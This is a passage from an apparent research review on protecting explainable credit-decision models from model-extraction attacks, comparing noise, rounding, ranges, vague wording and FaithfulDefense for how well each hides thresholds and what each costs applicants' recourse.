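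In their 2026 review, Oksuz and colleagues also say, in general terms, that differential privacy isn't designed to keep a model confidential and that an attacker can still copy a model trained with it. If a bank trains its model this way, the privacy guarantee extends to explanations computed only from that model, which protects past customers but not the bank's decision thresholds. Such noise may still hinder copying in an experiment, but that would be a side effect, and the value of ε doesn't predict its size.

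### Noise that helped the attacker

Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2023), who built the AUTOLYCUS attack, ran the most direct tests of noise on stated values. In *AUTOLYCUS*, they first added noise to the training data, with ε between 1 and about 1.1. This had no significant effect on the model's decision boundaries and did not reduce the attack's success.

They then added Laplace noise to the bin edges in LIME's explanations, using the crop data. To set the amount of noise, they removed as many training records as the attacker had queries and measured how far the edges moved. At ε = 1, drawing new noise for each query, which they call dynamic distortion, made the attack stronger. AUTOLYCUS chooses its next query just past a bin edge, so moving the edges makes its queries more varied, and the surrogate model learns more from them. Static distortion, which uses the same noise for every query, also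 helped the attacker, but negligibly by comparison.

That fits the later finding by Magara and colleagues that an attack without explanations did better when it spread its queries more widely. If an attacker uses the stated values only as hints about where to query, moderately wrong values are nearly as useful as correct ones.

A low enough ε prevented extraction, but Oksuz and colleagues report that in these cases the noise damaged the explanations' usefulness more than it damaged the copying, and that some of the edges were mathematically impossible. They give no score for usefulness, so the comparison is their judgement. But it agrees with the calculation for the savings threshold, where noise large enough to spoil the copy also produced negative savings.

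The test is limited because LIME's edges don't depend on the model, so adding noise to them hides nothing about it. Noise should hinder an attack more than it hindered AUTOLYCUS if the attack copies a tree's real thresholds from counterfactuals directly into a surrogate.

Oksuz and colleagues also expect noise to fail for SHAP's rankings. It would change the order in which the attack varies the features, but the differences would even out over many queries. The noise could still mislead a user about which features mattered in their own case. Rounding the confidence scores didn't help either, because the attack never uses them.

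Deliberate distortion has protected models little better than random noise. Yan and colleagues, whose work on image classifiers Oksuz and colleagues review, tested one of their attacks against explanations that the service had slightly altered to mislead. The alterations changed the copy's accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on photographs of house numbers and by 0.65 points on photographs of animals and vehicles. The copy could still learn nearly as much from the altered explanations, even though they looked different.

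### Counterfactuals from a noisy generator

The best evidence in favour of noise concerns counterfactuals. *Knowledge Distillation-Based Model Extraction Attack using GAN-based Private Counterfactual Explanations* (Ezzeddine, Ayoub and Giordano, 2024) adds noise while training the explainer, which consists of two neural networks trained against each other. A generator produces altered versions of a person's details, and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real records, which pushes the generator towards realistic ones. In the private version, each training step limits the influence of any single record on the generator and then adds noise.

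The attacker knew nothing about the data and sent the service up to 1,000 random points. The surrogate learned to imitate both the service's decisions and the probabilities it returned. The experiments used three datasets. Give Me Some Credit covers 150,000 borrowers, some of whom got into financial distress within two years. The second dataset contains credit-card transactions, a few of them fraudulent. The third contains California housing districts, which the model sorted into those above and below the median house value.

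With ordinary counterfactuals, this attacker's surrogate reached 80% fidelity on the borrower data with 50 queries, while an attacker without counterfactuals needed more than 1,000. Private counterfactuals removed most of this advantage. The table gives the range of fidelity as the number of queries rose from 50 to 1,000.

| Data | Predictions only | With private counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 57–79% | 60–83% |
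| Card fraud | 60–81% | 63–82% |
| Housing | 59–75% | 59–68% |

For the first two datasets, this is about as much as any protection of explanations can achieve, because the marginal leakage is down to a few points. On the housing dataset, private counterfactuals left the attacker worse off than no counterfactuals at all, but this overstates the protection, because an attacker can ignore them and still reach 75%. The attacker can find out which approach is better by training one copy with the counterfactuals and one without, then checking both against a few fresh predictions.

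The absolute percentages are also hard to interpret, because about 93% of the borrowers were good risks. On a representative test set, a surrogate that approved everyone would probably have scored above 90%, higher than any of these copies. Either the test cases were more evenly split between good and bad risks than the population, or all of the copies were poor.

The explanations got worse on most measures. Ezzeddine and colleagues measured prediction gain, which is how far the suggested change raises the model's probability for the outcome the person wants. With private counterfactuals, it fell from 0.243 to 0.121 for borrowers and from 0.700 to 0.445 for card fraud. For example, a borrower with a modelled 30% chance of approval would reach about 42% with the average private counterfactual and still be refused. On the housing data, however, the noisy explainer did better on two measures.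 Prediction gain rose slightly, from 0.633 to 0.678, and the suggested changes were only about a quarter of the size. Prediction gain is an average, so it doesn't show how many people would have got a different decision.

A third measure, how closely the counterfactuals resembled real records, suggests why the protection worked. Ordinary counterfactuals were more realistic than the attacker's random points, so they revealed what typical borrowers or districts look like. Private counterfactuals were about as unrealistic as the random points, and for card fraud they were less realistic. The noise may therefore have hidden the distribution of the training data more than the position of any threshold, which is closer to the purpose of differential privacy. The noise would be less of an obstacle to an attacker who already has realistic records. In the experiments by Aïvodji and colleagues, even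 knowing how common each value was helped the attacker considerably, and much of that information is freely available in census tables.

*On the interplay of Explainability, Privacy and Predictive Performance*, the 2025 follow-up by Ezzeddine, Akel and colleagues, varied the amount of noise and added it to the explainer, the model or both. With ordinary counterfactuals, the fidelity of the copied housing model rose from 70% at 50 queries to 80% at 1,000. With the highest noise level in the explainer, it rose from 50% to 72%. Half of the districts are above the median, so random guessing would achieve 50%, and an attacker with only 50 queries learned essentially nothing. At 1,000 queries, the same noise lowered fidelity by eight percentage points.

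The noise damaged the explanations far more. Prediction gain on the housing data fell from 0.488 to 0.055, so the average suggestion barely changed the model's prediction. On the second dataset, brain-wave recordings that show whether a person's eyes are open, it fell from 0.568 to 0.222. This study did not test an attacker who had no counterfactuals. In the 2024 study, which used a different surrogate, predictions alone gave 75% on the housing data. If that result is a fair guide, the heaviest noise made the explanations useless to an attacker and nearly useless to everyone else.

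Adding noise to both the model's training and the explainer worked best against copying. With a little noise in the training alone, fidelity reached 76%, and adding noise to the explainer lowered the maximum to 70%. But noise in the model also affects its decisions. On the brain-wave data, the heaviest model noise reduced accuracy from 94% to 85%, and recall, the share of positive cases that the model finds, from 90% to 66%. A bank that accepted such a loss to make its model harder to steal would make worse lending decisions, and the model would be less valuable to a thief.

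### Noise that hides a person's sex or race

Noise looks much better in a study of a different attack. In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested attribute inference, in which an attacker tries to guess a sensitive detail about a person, such as sex, race or age group, from the explanation of that person's case. The attacker saw only the importance scores from one of four explanation tools, including LIME and SHAP. The data came from the US census and from records of Taiwanese credit-card customers, criminal defendants in Florida and American hospital patients.

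Adding noise to the finished explanations reduced the attack's success in all but 9 of 128 tests. The largest reduction was 49%, which left the attacker's success close to that of guessing. Noise of an arbitrary size worked about as well as noise calibrated for differential privacy. Noise could help less on the credit data because the attack had hardly worked there without it.

Adding noise while training the model was an unreliable defense. It reduced the attack's success in 44% of cases and increased it in the others. It also made the models worse. In the most extreme setting, accuracy on the credit data fell from 75% to 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

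Allana and colleagues also found that adding noise to the explanations left their faithfulness mostly unchanged, according to three automatic scores. The explanations were importance scores and contained no thresholds for anyone to copy or follow, so the experiment doesn't show that a bank can blur its explanations without making them less useful. The noise was strong enough to wipe out the traces of sex and race, so it is a little odd that the faithfulness scores barely changed. One possible reason is that these scores are not very sensitive.

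The difference between the two attacks matters more. An attacker who wants to know one applicant's race has only one explanation to work with, and it contains only a faint trace of race, which modest noise can hide. Someone copying a model can combine hundreds of explanations about hundreds of people, all of which depend on the same thresholds. Attacks on training records show a similar pattern. Oksuz and colleagues report that a combination of clipping, masking and noise reduced membership leakage by 46.5% to 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness. No test of noise against copying has shown nearly as good a result.

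These studies did not ask people whether they could still use explanations with noise in them. Allana's 2026 description of doctoral work in progress, *Conceptualisation and Implementation of Human-centric Privacy Preserving Framework for Explainable AI*, lists a user study of privacy-protected explanations among the work still to be planned.

### Attackers who adapt and attackers who can't

In most of these tests, the attacker did not adjust for the noise. AUTOLYCUS treated the false edges as real, and the surrogates in the two studies by Ezzeddine and her co-authors trained on private counterfactuals just as they would on ordinary ones. Oksuz and colleagues, whose review covers work up to August 2026, list this among the open problems. Researchers often test defences against a fixed attacker, although a real one could combine repeated noisy explanations or derive explanations from a surrogate.

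Noise that failed against a naive attacker would presumably also fail against a clever one, but where noise succeeded, as with private counterfactuals, the measured protection is closer to a best case. An attacker who receives a private counterfactual can ask the service for a prediction on it. If the decision has changed, a threshold lies somewhere between the original applicant and the counterfactual, and a few more predictions will find it. If the decision hasn't changed, the attacker has lost one query. Khouna and colleagues refined rough counterfactuals in this way, although theirs contained no deliberately added noise.

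Noise is more useful against someone who can't query the model, such as a person who collects refusal letters. In the earlier example, three known decisions placed the savings threshold between £900 and £1,300. If every value in that range is equally likely, the collector's uncertainty has a standard deviation of about £115. A figure with Laplace noise of scale £100 has a standard deviation of £141, so one letter locates the threshold less precisely than the three decisions do. Averaging ten letters with fresh noise reduces the standard deviation to about £45. If the noise is fixed per model, all ten letters give the same figure, and the collector learns no more from ten than from one.

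Even here the bank protects very little if the model has only one savings threshold, since the collector's guess of £1,100 was already right about 99% of applicants over 25. But if an applicant to a bank with a deeper tree passes ten thresholds on the way to a decision, and each stated value would misdirect 1% of the people who reach it, a copy built from those values sends up to 10% of applicants down a wrong path. Fixed noise could therefore protect a large tree from a collector who has only letters. It would also harm applicants, because an explanation that lists several of those thresholds is much more likely to contain one that is too low.

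A lender can thus make copying somewhat harder and keep its advice valid if it decides only on real applications, fixes its noise per model and draws that noise from the positive half of the distribution, as long as applicants can afford to overshoot. The same noise gives almost no protection to a service that answers "What if?" questions about invented people, because attackers need only about ten more predictions for each threshold. Applicants to such a service would still save toward the wrong figure.

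## Words and ranges in place of numbers

A bank can give the applicant an imprecise but correct answer instead of a precise figure with added noise, which is usually wrong. The phrase "slightly more" in the Fact Sheets by Sokol and Flach follows this idea. The bank can do this in four ways, which are easy to confuse because two of them can produce the same sentence. The table shows what the bank might write to the 40-year-old who has £400 in savings and needs more than £1,000.

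| Method | Reply | When the reply is false | What an attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | You needed more than £1,000 | If the bank rounded down and the reader takes the figure as exact | A band as wide as the rounding step |
| Stated range | The threshold is between £800 and £1,200 | If the threshold is outside the range | A band with both ends given |
| Word with a fixed, hidden definition | You needed slightly more savings | If the gap doesn't fit the definition, which only the bank can check | A band measured from the applicant's own savings, for anyone who knows the definition |
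| Vague word | You needed slightly more savings | Only in clear cases | Some values become more likely than others, with no firm limits |

The last two methods differ only in how the bank picks the word. In *The utility of vagueness*, Green and van Deemter use the standard definition, in which a vague word has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word applies. They note that researchers have often credited vagueness with benefits after testing something else. One study added a margin of plus or minus 3% to a figure, which gives a range with exact limits. Another added labels such as "fair" and "good", but printed them beside a plot that showed exactly where each label began. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025), in *VAQUUM*, also note that a word like "few" stops being vague once somebody defines its range. A program that follows a fixed rule therefore never uses a vague word, even if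 the customer reads it as vague. To use a truly vague word, the bank would need a clerk or a language model to choose it without a fixed rule.

### Rounding

If the savings threshold were £1,130 and the bank rounded to the nearest £100, it would state £1,100 and then refuse an applicant who had saved £1,110. Rounding to the nearest step lowers the figure about half the time, so recourse validity is about 50%, the same as with symmetric noise. If the bank always rounds up, every stated figure is high enough, but applicants save about £50 more than they need to on average. An attacker who knows the rounding rule still needs only seven predictions to find the exact threshold.

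Rounding up makes applicants overshoot the threshold by slightly more than noise drawn from the positive half of the distribution does. Noise with a scale of £100 leaves about 300 likely values and an average overshoot of £100. Rounding up to the next £300 also leaves 300 values, but the average overshoot is £150. However, rounding ensures that nobody overshoots by more than £300.

A rounded figure also looks approximate, while a noisy figure such as £930 looks exact. Teigen (2022) reports in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a research review, that round numbers work as a hedge, much like the word "about". People don't seem to mind rounded figures. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked 41 people to imagine that a lender had refused them and to choose between two versions of the same advice,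 such as raising a monthly income of $5,000 to $5,257.29 or to $5,500. Over ten such pairs each, they chose the rounded version 50.64% of the time, and they gave reasons about how hard the change would be, not how the number looked. Because they saw both versions side by side, the study doesn't show how they would have reacted to a rounded figure alone.

Experiments on copying have tested rounding mainly on the confidence scores that come with predictions. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places did not protect models that output class probabilities. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one that used only decisions. For most of their classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack, which used exact scores to tell leaves apart, because different leaves then had the same score. In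 *ES Attack* (2020), which tested a later attack on neural networks, rounding to two decimals had no effect, and rounding to one weakened the attack without stopping it.

*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) concludes that less precise output does not generally prevent attackers from reconstructing a network's internal parameters. Rounding defeats attacks that rely on tiny differences in the output, but other attacks need only the decisions. Rounding the threshold in an explanation does not generally prevent copying either, because the bank still decides by the exact threshold.

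### Stated ranges

An interval explanation gives a range of values instead of a single one. The range in the table is flawed because its midpoint is exactly the £1,000 threshold. If a bank always centres the range on the threshold, an attacker who notices the pattern can find the threshold by calculating the midpoint.

Placing the range at random around the threshold is only a little better. If each letter gives a different £400 range that contains the threshold, someone who collects the letters can narrow the threshold down to the part that all the ranges share. With n letters, that part is on average 2 × £400/(n + 1) wide, which is about £73 for ten letters. It is safer to give everyone the same fixed band, such as £500 to £1,500, because the bands in further letters then add no information about the threshold.

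A range is useful to applicants because reaching its upper end is always enough to meet the threshold. The results of a user study by Röber, Goedhart and Festor (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, also favoured intervals over single values.

Ranges with only one end are riskier for the reader. If the threshold is £1,000, "You needed at least £500" is literally true. But Teigen argues that listeners expect the real value to be near the stated limit, because a speaker with a much larger value in mind would normally state a higher limit. A bank could therefore protect its threshold with a true statement that leads applicants to save far too little.

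### Three letters that reveal an age threshold

A word with a fixed definition is a range in disguise. Suppose the bank's program writes "slightly older" when the threshold is one to five years above the applicant's age, and "much older" when the gap is larger. Three refused applicants compare their letters:

- The 22-year-old needed to be "slightly older", so the threshold is above 22 and at most 27.
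- The 19-year-old needed to be "much older", so it is above 24.
- The 20-year-old needed to be "slightly older", so it is at most 25.

Only a threshold of 25 is consistent with all three letters, although none of them contains a number. The refusals by themselves would have shown only that the threshold is 22 or higher, so nearly all of the leaked information comes from the letters' wording.

The three ages were convenient because the program switches from "much" to "slightly" between 19 and 20, and the collector happened to know someone on each side. If the three people had been 21, 22 and 23, their letters would all have contained "slightly older", leaving 24, 25 and 26 as possible thresholds.

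Someone who can ask about invented applicants gains much less from such wording. In a letter to a 20-year-old, "slightly older" gives the same information as the approval of a 26-year-old, because both mean that the threshold is at most 25. Each phrase therefore gives about as much information as one extra prediction, and often less than a prediction the attacker would have chosen. In the savings search, an attacker who knows that "slightly more" means up to £1,000 more needs thirteen predictions instead of fourteen.

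### Definitions that are unknown, overlap or vary

If the three applicants don't know that "slightly" means by at most five years, they can work out from their letters only that the threshold is 20 plus the longest gap that still counts as slight. Someone who is sure that this gap is between three and eight years is left with six possible thresholds, from 23 to 28, one for each possible gap.

An attacker who can choose queries can remove this uncertainty. Tramèr and colleagues faced a similar obstacle on Amazon's machine-learning service, which sorted numerical features into bins before using them and didn't reveal where the bins began. They located the boundaries by varying one feature at a time and noting where the output changed. Their copies matched the originals on every input they tested. An attacker could find the point where "much" becomes "slightly" in the same way. Knowing that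 point is of little use for a single threshold, which the predictions reveal anyway, but it then helps the attacker work out every other age threshold in the tree.

Overlapping definitions slow a collector down. If "slightly" covers gaps of one to six years and "much" covers gaps of four years or more, the program can use either word for a gap of four, five or six years. The same three letters now leave four possible thresholds, from 23 to 26. With enough letters, though, the collector will see a 19-year-old who got "slightly" and a 21-year-old who got "much", and only a threshold of 25 fits both.

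If different clerks write the letters, they may also define the words differently. A strict clerk might write "much older" to a 20-year-old, while a generous one writes "slightly older" to a 19-year-old. A collector who assumes that "slightly" means up to five years would conclude that the threshold is both above 25 and at most 24. The collector would at least learn from the contradiction that the assumption was wrong.

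The collector would then have to work with probabilities. For an applicant of age x who received the word w, the probability of a threshold t follows from Bayes' rule:

P(t | w, x) ∝ P(w | t − x) × P(t).

The first factor on the right is how often clerks use the word for a gap of that size, and the second is how likely the threshold was before the letter arrived. A survey can estimate the first factor. In a similar survey, reported in *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) asked 809 people for the lowest, best and highest number that phrases such as "very unlikely" could mean. They averaged the answers into a curve for each phrase that shows how well each number fits it. A vague word therefore still reveals information, but the collector needs more letters to use it.

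### Slightly more than what?

The 40-year-old with £400 needs £600 more, and whether that is "slightly more" depends on the comparison:

- Relative to the person, it is an increase of 150%, so "much more" seems right.
- Relative to the feature's range of £0 to £10,000, it is 6%, so "slightly more" seems right.
- Relative to the population, the bank could count how many people the applicant would overtake. If a quarter of people have less than £300 and half have less than £900, that is at least a fifth of them, and "somewhat more" might fit.

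A rule that uses a percentage of the applicant's own savings doesn't work for someone with no savings. A rule based on the customer population produces different wording as the customers change, even if the threshold stays the same, and it reveals a little about how much money they have.

Using the feature's range is simple, but it ignores how hard a change is for the applicant to make. For ages from 18 to 79, 8% of the range is about five years, and for savings it is £800. The program would call both changes slight, although an applicant can save £800 in 16 months by putting aside £50 a month and can't speed up ageing. Small counts are also hard to describe this way, because going from three loans to two is the smallest possible change but reduces the number by a third.

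People adjust their words to the context without thinking about it. Wong and colleagues showed 203 people photographs containing 2 to 100 objects and asked how accurate statements such as "There are many apples in the image" were. Across 20,300 ratings, the number of objects had the largest effect on whether people accepted "few" or "many", but the area the objects covered and their usual size in real life also mattered. For the same count, people accepted "many" more readily for large things than for small ones.

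If an applicant asks a chatbot what "slightly more" means, the answer may not depend much on the word. Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, turn ten words from "slightly" to "drastically" into numbers. Asked to give a task "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" or "mildly" more time, the model typically set the task's share to 50% for each word. For "moderately" more, it chose only 45%. When the instructions included the current share, that number explained about ten times as much of the variation as the word did. When the current share was 75%, the model typically chose 80% for all ten words. Tabach tested one model on one artificial task and did not compare it with people, who may be just as inconsistent.

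### How people read words that have definitions

The closest large body of evidence on how people read vague quantities concerns probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses such words with fixed, published definitions. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

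*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested whether readers understand the panel's words for probability. The study gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences, mostly taken unchanged from the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best estimate of the intended probability, along with the lowest and highest values that seemed possible. One group saw only the words, and another could click to open the official table of numerical ranges. A third group saw the official range next to each word, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

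Participants who saw no numbers in the text gave a median estimate of 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Access to the table helped little. Printing the range in the text reduced the share of best estimates that contradicted the official definitions from 53% to 41%, which is still high given that participants could see the correct range.

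Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, 2014). They collected almost 11,000 responses, according to Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016). In every sample, readers gave estimates closer to 50% than the panel intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Participants who had only a link to the definitions clicked it about one time in eight.

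Wintle and colleagues found a larger benefit from printed ranges when they tested 924 people on sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how much each reader's range overlapped with the official range. For example, a reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, scores 53%, because the ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together. The average score was 32% with words alone and 66% with the range in brackets. A link to the table, or a box that appeared when the reader pointed at the word, made little difference.

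A panel could also change its definitions to match ordinary usage. Budescu reports an attempt that used American answers to set new limits and then checked them against British and Australian answers. About 40% of the estimates agreed with the new definitions, compared with 26% for the official ones. Agreement stayed below half because people disagree with one another about what the words mean. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, reports that most studies find each person reads such words fairly consistently, but that the differences between people are large.

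None of these experiments tested "slightly more savings". Readers might disagree even more about that phrase, because probabilities at least have fixed ends at 0% and 100%. If a bank wants its customers to understand "slightly", the evidence favours printing the range next to it, as in "slightly more savings (up to £1,000 more)". But the bank is then disclosing a range, which an attacker can read too.

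### Whether vagueness itself helps the reader

Vague words might still be easier to take in than exact ones, which would be a reason to prefer them. Green and van Deemter tested this in a series of experiments in which people had to pick a square containing a certain number of dots as quickly as they could.

In a pilot experiment, people received either an exact instruction, such as "Choose the square with seven dots", or a vague one, such as "Choose the square with many dots". Vagueness made no overall difference. The next experiment avoided numbers small enough to recognise at a glance, and the vague instructions led to faster and more accurate choices.

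That looked like a benefit of vagueness, but the vague instructions also differed from the exact ones in two other ways. They contained no numbers, and they let people simply compare two squares, whereas "45 dots" required a judgement of how many dots there were. Green and van Deemter separated these explanations in two further experiments. One of them used three squares and four kinds of instruction:

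| | With a number | Without a number |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The square with 16 dots | The square with the fewest dots |
| Vague | A square with about 20 dots | A square with few dots |

People were faster when the instruction contained no number. Whether it was vague or exact made no difference in either column.

In the other experiment, with 38 participants, every instruction contained a number. People were faster when they only had to compare squares ("fewer than 20 dots") than when they had to match a number ("6 dots"). Vagueness had no overall effect here either. People responded slightly faster to "far fewer than 20" than to "fewer than 20", perhaps because only one square fitted the first phrase while two fitted the second. Green and van Deemter conclude that the benefits people attribute to vagueness may come from other features of vague phrases. Van Deemter had argued the opposite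 on theoretical grounds. *Vagueness facilitates search* argues that vague words can help people find things that differ only by degrees.

If the conclusion holds for explanations, vague wording does not help a bank's customers. A phrase such as "more savings than the typical applicant" has a precise meaning but contains no number, so it should be as easy to read as a vague one. However, picking out a square is much simpler than planning a year of saving, and an applicant still needs to know when they have saved enough.

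### Words against noise

Words have an advantage over noise that is redrawn for each reply, because an attacker can't average a hundred replies of "slightly more". They don't have this advantage over fixed noise, which also gives the same answer each time.

Words also have boundaries, which a collector can find by comparing applicants. Suppose that "slightly more" means up to £500 more and "much more" means anything above that, and that the refused applicants over 25 have savings spread evenly between £0 and £1,000. The program then switches from "much more" to "slightly more" at savings of £500. A collector who knows the definition finds the highest savings that got "much more" and the lowest that got "slightly more", and adds £500 to each. The threshold lies between the two results. The table compares the average width of that range with the 95% range from noisy figures, ignoring what a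 collector could learn from the refusals alone.

| Letters collected | Words with a known definition | Fresh noise, scale £100 | Noise fixed per model, scale £100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £182 | £175 | £600 |
| 100 | £20 | £55 | £600 |

With ten letters, words protect the threshold about as well as fresh noise, but with a hundred they protect it less well. This is because the gap around the switching point shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of letters, which is faster than averaging removes noise. A larger set of words would reveal the threshold even faster. If the bank used four words, with boundaries at £250, £500 and £750, ten letters would narrow the threshold to a range of about £60.

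This calculation is for an invented bank. Researchers seem not to have tried a copying attack on verbal explanations. Khouna and colleagues leave the effect of privacy-preserving counterfactuals on their attack to future work.

If the definition is secret and the collector knows only that "slightly" ends somewhere between £300 and £700, no number of letters can narrow the threshold to a range smaller than £400 from the words alone. The unknown limit shifts every estimate by the same amount, so it acts like noise fixed per model. It has the same weakness, because a collector who learns one savings threshold another way, such as from a few approvals close to it, can work out the limit and use it to find all the others. The definition would also have to stay secret from applicants, who need it most.

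If the program chooses its words at random, an attacker can again estimate the gap by averaging repeated replies. Suppose the program always writes "slightly older" for gaps of up to three years and never for gaps of eight years or more, and that in between the probability falls by 20 percentage points per year. For the 20-year-old, whose gap is five years, the probability is 60%. An attacker who asks a hundred times and counts the replies can estimate that probability with a standard error of about five percentage points, or a quarter of a year in the gap. Under a fixed rule, the attacker would have received the same words all hundred times and learned only that the gap was at most five years.

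## Revealing less without altering the values

A bank can also hide a threshold by leaving out part of the truth. Suppose the real threshold is £1,000, and the bank tells the 40-year-old with £400 that it refuses everyone with savings below £600. This is true but incomplete, because the bank also refuses people with savings between £600 and £1,000. If the bank instead added noise and told the same person that £930 would have been enough, the explanation would be false.

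A statement is false if the model would give even one person it covers a different decision from the one stated. If everyone it covers would get the stated decision, the statement is true, and leaving other people out only makes it incomplete.

The £600 statement barely helps an attacker. The refusal alone shows that the threshold is at least £400, and the statement raises that minimum to about £600. Finding the exact threshold among the remaining 9,400 or so values still takes fourteen predictions, the same as with no explanation.

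### Rules that are true of everyone they cover

Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, turned this idea into a method called FaithfulDefense. It works on logical models, which make decisions using if-then conditions. The model has to take the form of a decision set, a list of rules that each consist of one or more conditions. The bank refuses anyone who meets all the conditions of at least one rule. Any decision tree can be rewritten this way, and the two-split loan model becomes two rules:

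- Refuse anyone aged 25 or under.
- Refuse anyone with savings of £1,000 or less.

The obvious way to explain a refusal, stating the rule the applicant met, reveals a lot when the rule is wide. It shows the decision for everyone the rule covers, and the rule's edge is the model's own threshold. The attacker can also add the rule to the copy, which then refuses anyone covered by a collected rule and uses an ordinary surrogate for everyone else. For the loan model, two refusals could be enough to complete the copy.

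FaithfulDefense keeps the rule but adds other conditions that are true of the applicant. In an example from the paper, the model's rule is "income below 5,000" and the explanation is "income below 5,000 and aged 20 or under". The explanation covers fewer people, so an attacker learns fewer decisions from it. Zhong and colleagues count an explanation as faithful if it contains every condition of a rule that the applicant met, even if it adds others. They argue that the designer could have split the income rule into one for people aged 20 or under and one for older people. No decision would change, and the explanation would then be one of the model's actual rules.

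The explanation keeps the original rule, so it can still contain the real threshold. The 40-year-old might learn that the bank refuses people who have savings of £1,000 or less, are over 35 and have fewer than two open loans. A reader can't tell which of these numbers matter to the model, but an attacker who can get predictions for invented applicants needs only three more to find out. Raising the savings to £1,001 leads to an approval, while lowering the age to 35 or adding a second loan doesn't change the decision.

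The £600 statement protects the threshold better, and the same argument justifies it, since the bank could split its savings rule at £600. FaithfulDefense could produce this statement if "savings below £600" were among the conditions it can add and the bank then left out the £1,000 condition, which would be redundant.

### Choosing the conditions

FaithfulDefense looks for the added conditions that leave the fewest people covered. It also limits how many it adds, because long explanations are hard to read. Let B be the conditions of the rule, C the other conditions that are true of the applicant, and S(X) the set of people in the bank's records who meet every condition in X. The program then solves

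minimise |S(B ∪ A)| over all A ⊆ C with |A| ≤ l,

where l is the largest number of conditions it may add.

Each added condition rules some people out, so the task is to choose the conditions that together rule out the most. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem, a relative of set cover. It is difficult because the groups overlap. Suppose that 40 people in the bank's records meet the savings rule and that the program may add two of these three conditions:

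| Condition true of the applicant | People it rules out |
|---|---|
| Over 35 | 20 |
| Fewer than two open loans | 18 |
| Rents a home | 17 |

The quickest method is greedy, meaning that at each step it adds the condition that rules out the most remaining people. It starts with age, which rules out the 20 of the 40 people who are 35 or under. If those 20 include ten of the 18 people with two or more loans and nine of the 17 who don't rent, adding either of the other conditions rules out only eight more people and leaves 12. If nobody is in both the loan group and the non-renting group, choosing those two conditions instead would rule out 35 people and leave five.

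No known method finds the best choice quickly in every case. The greedy method always rules out at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) as many people as the best choice would, and it usually took less than a tenth of a second in the tests. Zhong and colleagues also built an exact version using integer programming, a method for optimising over whole numbers, and it usually finished within seconds.

Before creating a new explanation, FaithfulDefense checks whether an earlier one already covers the applicant and, if so, reuses it. An attacker who repeats a query therefore gets the same explanation each time, whereas if the system added fresh noise to each answer, the attacker could average it out.

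### Tests on three credit models

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 10,459 FICO records, the 1,000 records of German Credit and a public set of 480 loan applications. The rule-based models were about as accurate as random forests, so a lender would lose little by using them instead. On the FICO data, for example, the rules were right 71.3% of the time and a random forest 72.5%.

The attackers knew how common each value of each feature was but not how the features were related, and they could send 2,000 queries. They chose their queries in one of three ways:

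- at random, outside the areas that earlier explanations covered;
- with an algorithm that picks the most informative cases;
- by taking a feature that appeared often in the explanations and moving it just past the stated edge, for example from 5,000 to 5,001.

The last strategy usually extracted the most. Zhong and colleagues compared FaithfulDefense with giving the bare rule, adding true conditions at random, giving no explanation, and using LIME.

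On all three datasets, FaithfulDefense's explanations covered a smaller share of the refused applicants than the bare rule or the random conditions did. On the FICO and German data, the attackers' copies also usually made more mistakes, even after 2,000 queries, but the difference was less clear on the smallest dataset. In some tests, attackers with these explanations did about as badly as attackers with none, so the marginal leakage was close to zero.

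The size of the improvement is uncertain, because Zhong and colleagues show these results as curves without a summary number. Two of the datasets also had small test sets, of 200 and 96 people, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. Still, the printed thresholds seem to have helped the attackers less than they would in the two-split model. This may be because larger rule sets overlap, so an applicant who moves past the edge of one rule often still meets another.

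Accurate explanations can make a model slightly easier to copy than inaccurate ones. LIME's conditions wrongly covered 19.8% of the approved applicants in the FICO data and 15.7% in the German data, while FaithfulDefense's covered none. But when attackers moved features past the stated edges, FaithfulDefense sometimes protected the model slightly less well than LIME after about 1,000 queries. Attackers can add a true rule directly to their copy, but adding a false one introduces errors.

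### What the applicant still doesn't know

The applicant can't tell from the £600 statement how to get the loan. The bank never promised that £600 would be enough, but Teigen's work on how people read stated limits suggests that many would take it as a target. Everyone who stopped saving at £600 would be refused again. A false statement can produce better results, because if the bank added symmetric noise to the real threshold, half of the people who followed the advice would succeed.

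Extra conditions can mislead people in a different way. The 40-year-old who reads "over 35 and fewer than two open loans" might take out a second loan to escape the rule, or accuse the bank of discriminating against older people. The statement accurately describes a group that the bank refuses, but neither condition affected the decision. Zhong and colleagues would add a notice that there may be other reasons for the refusal, but this wouldn't tell applicants that the listed conditions may be irrelevant.

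Zhong and colleagues state that their method does not aim to provide recourse. They argue that people often can't change features such as their credit history, and that a bank doesn't know how much effort a change would take. They also point out that telling someone that changing a feature would reverse the decision reveals that the model uses that feature, which the method is meant to hide. Yet the paper also says people can use these explanations to make "improvements to their situation". To do that, an applicant would have to know which of the conditions matter.

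Applicants can still use the explanation to check their data. Someone who really has £4,000 can see from either version that the bank has the wrong figure.

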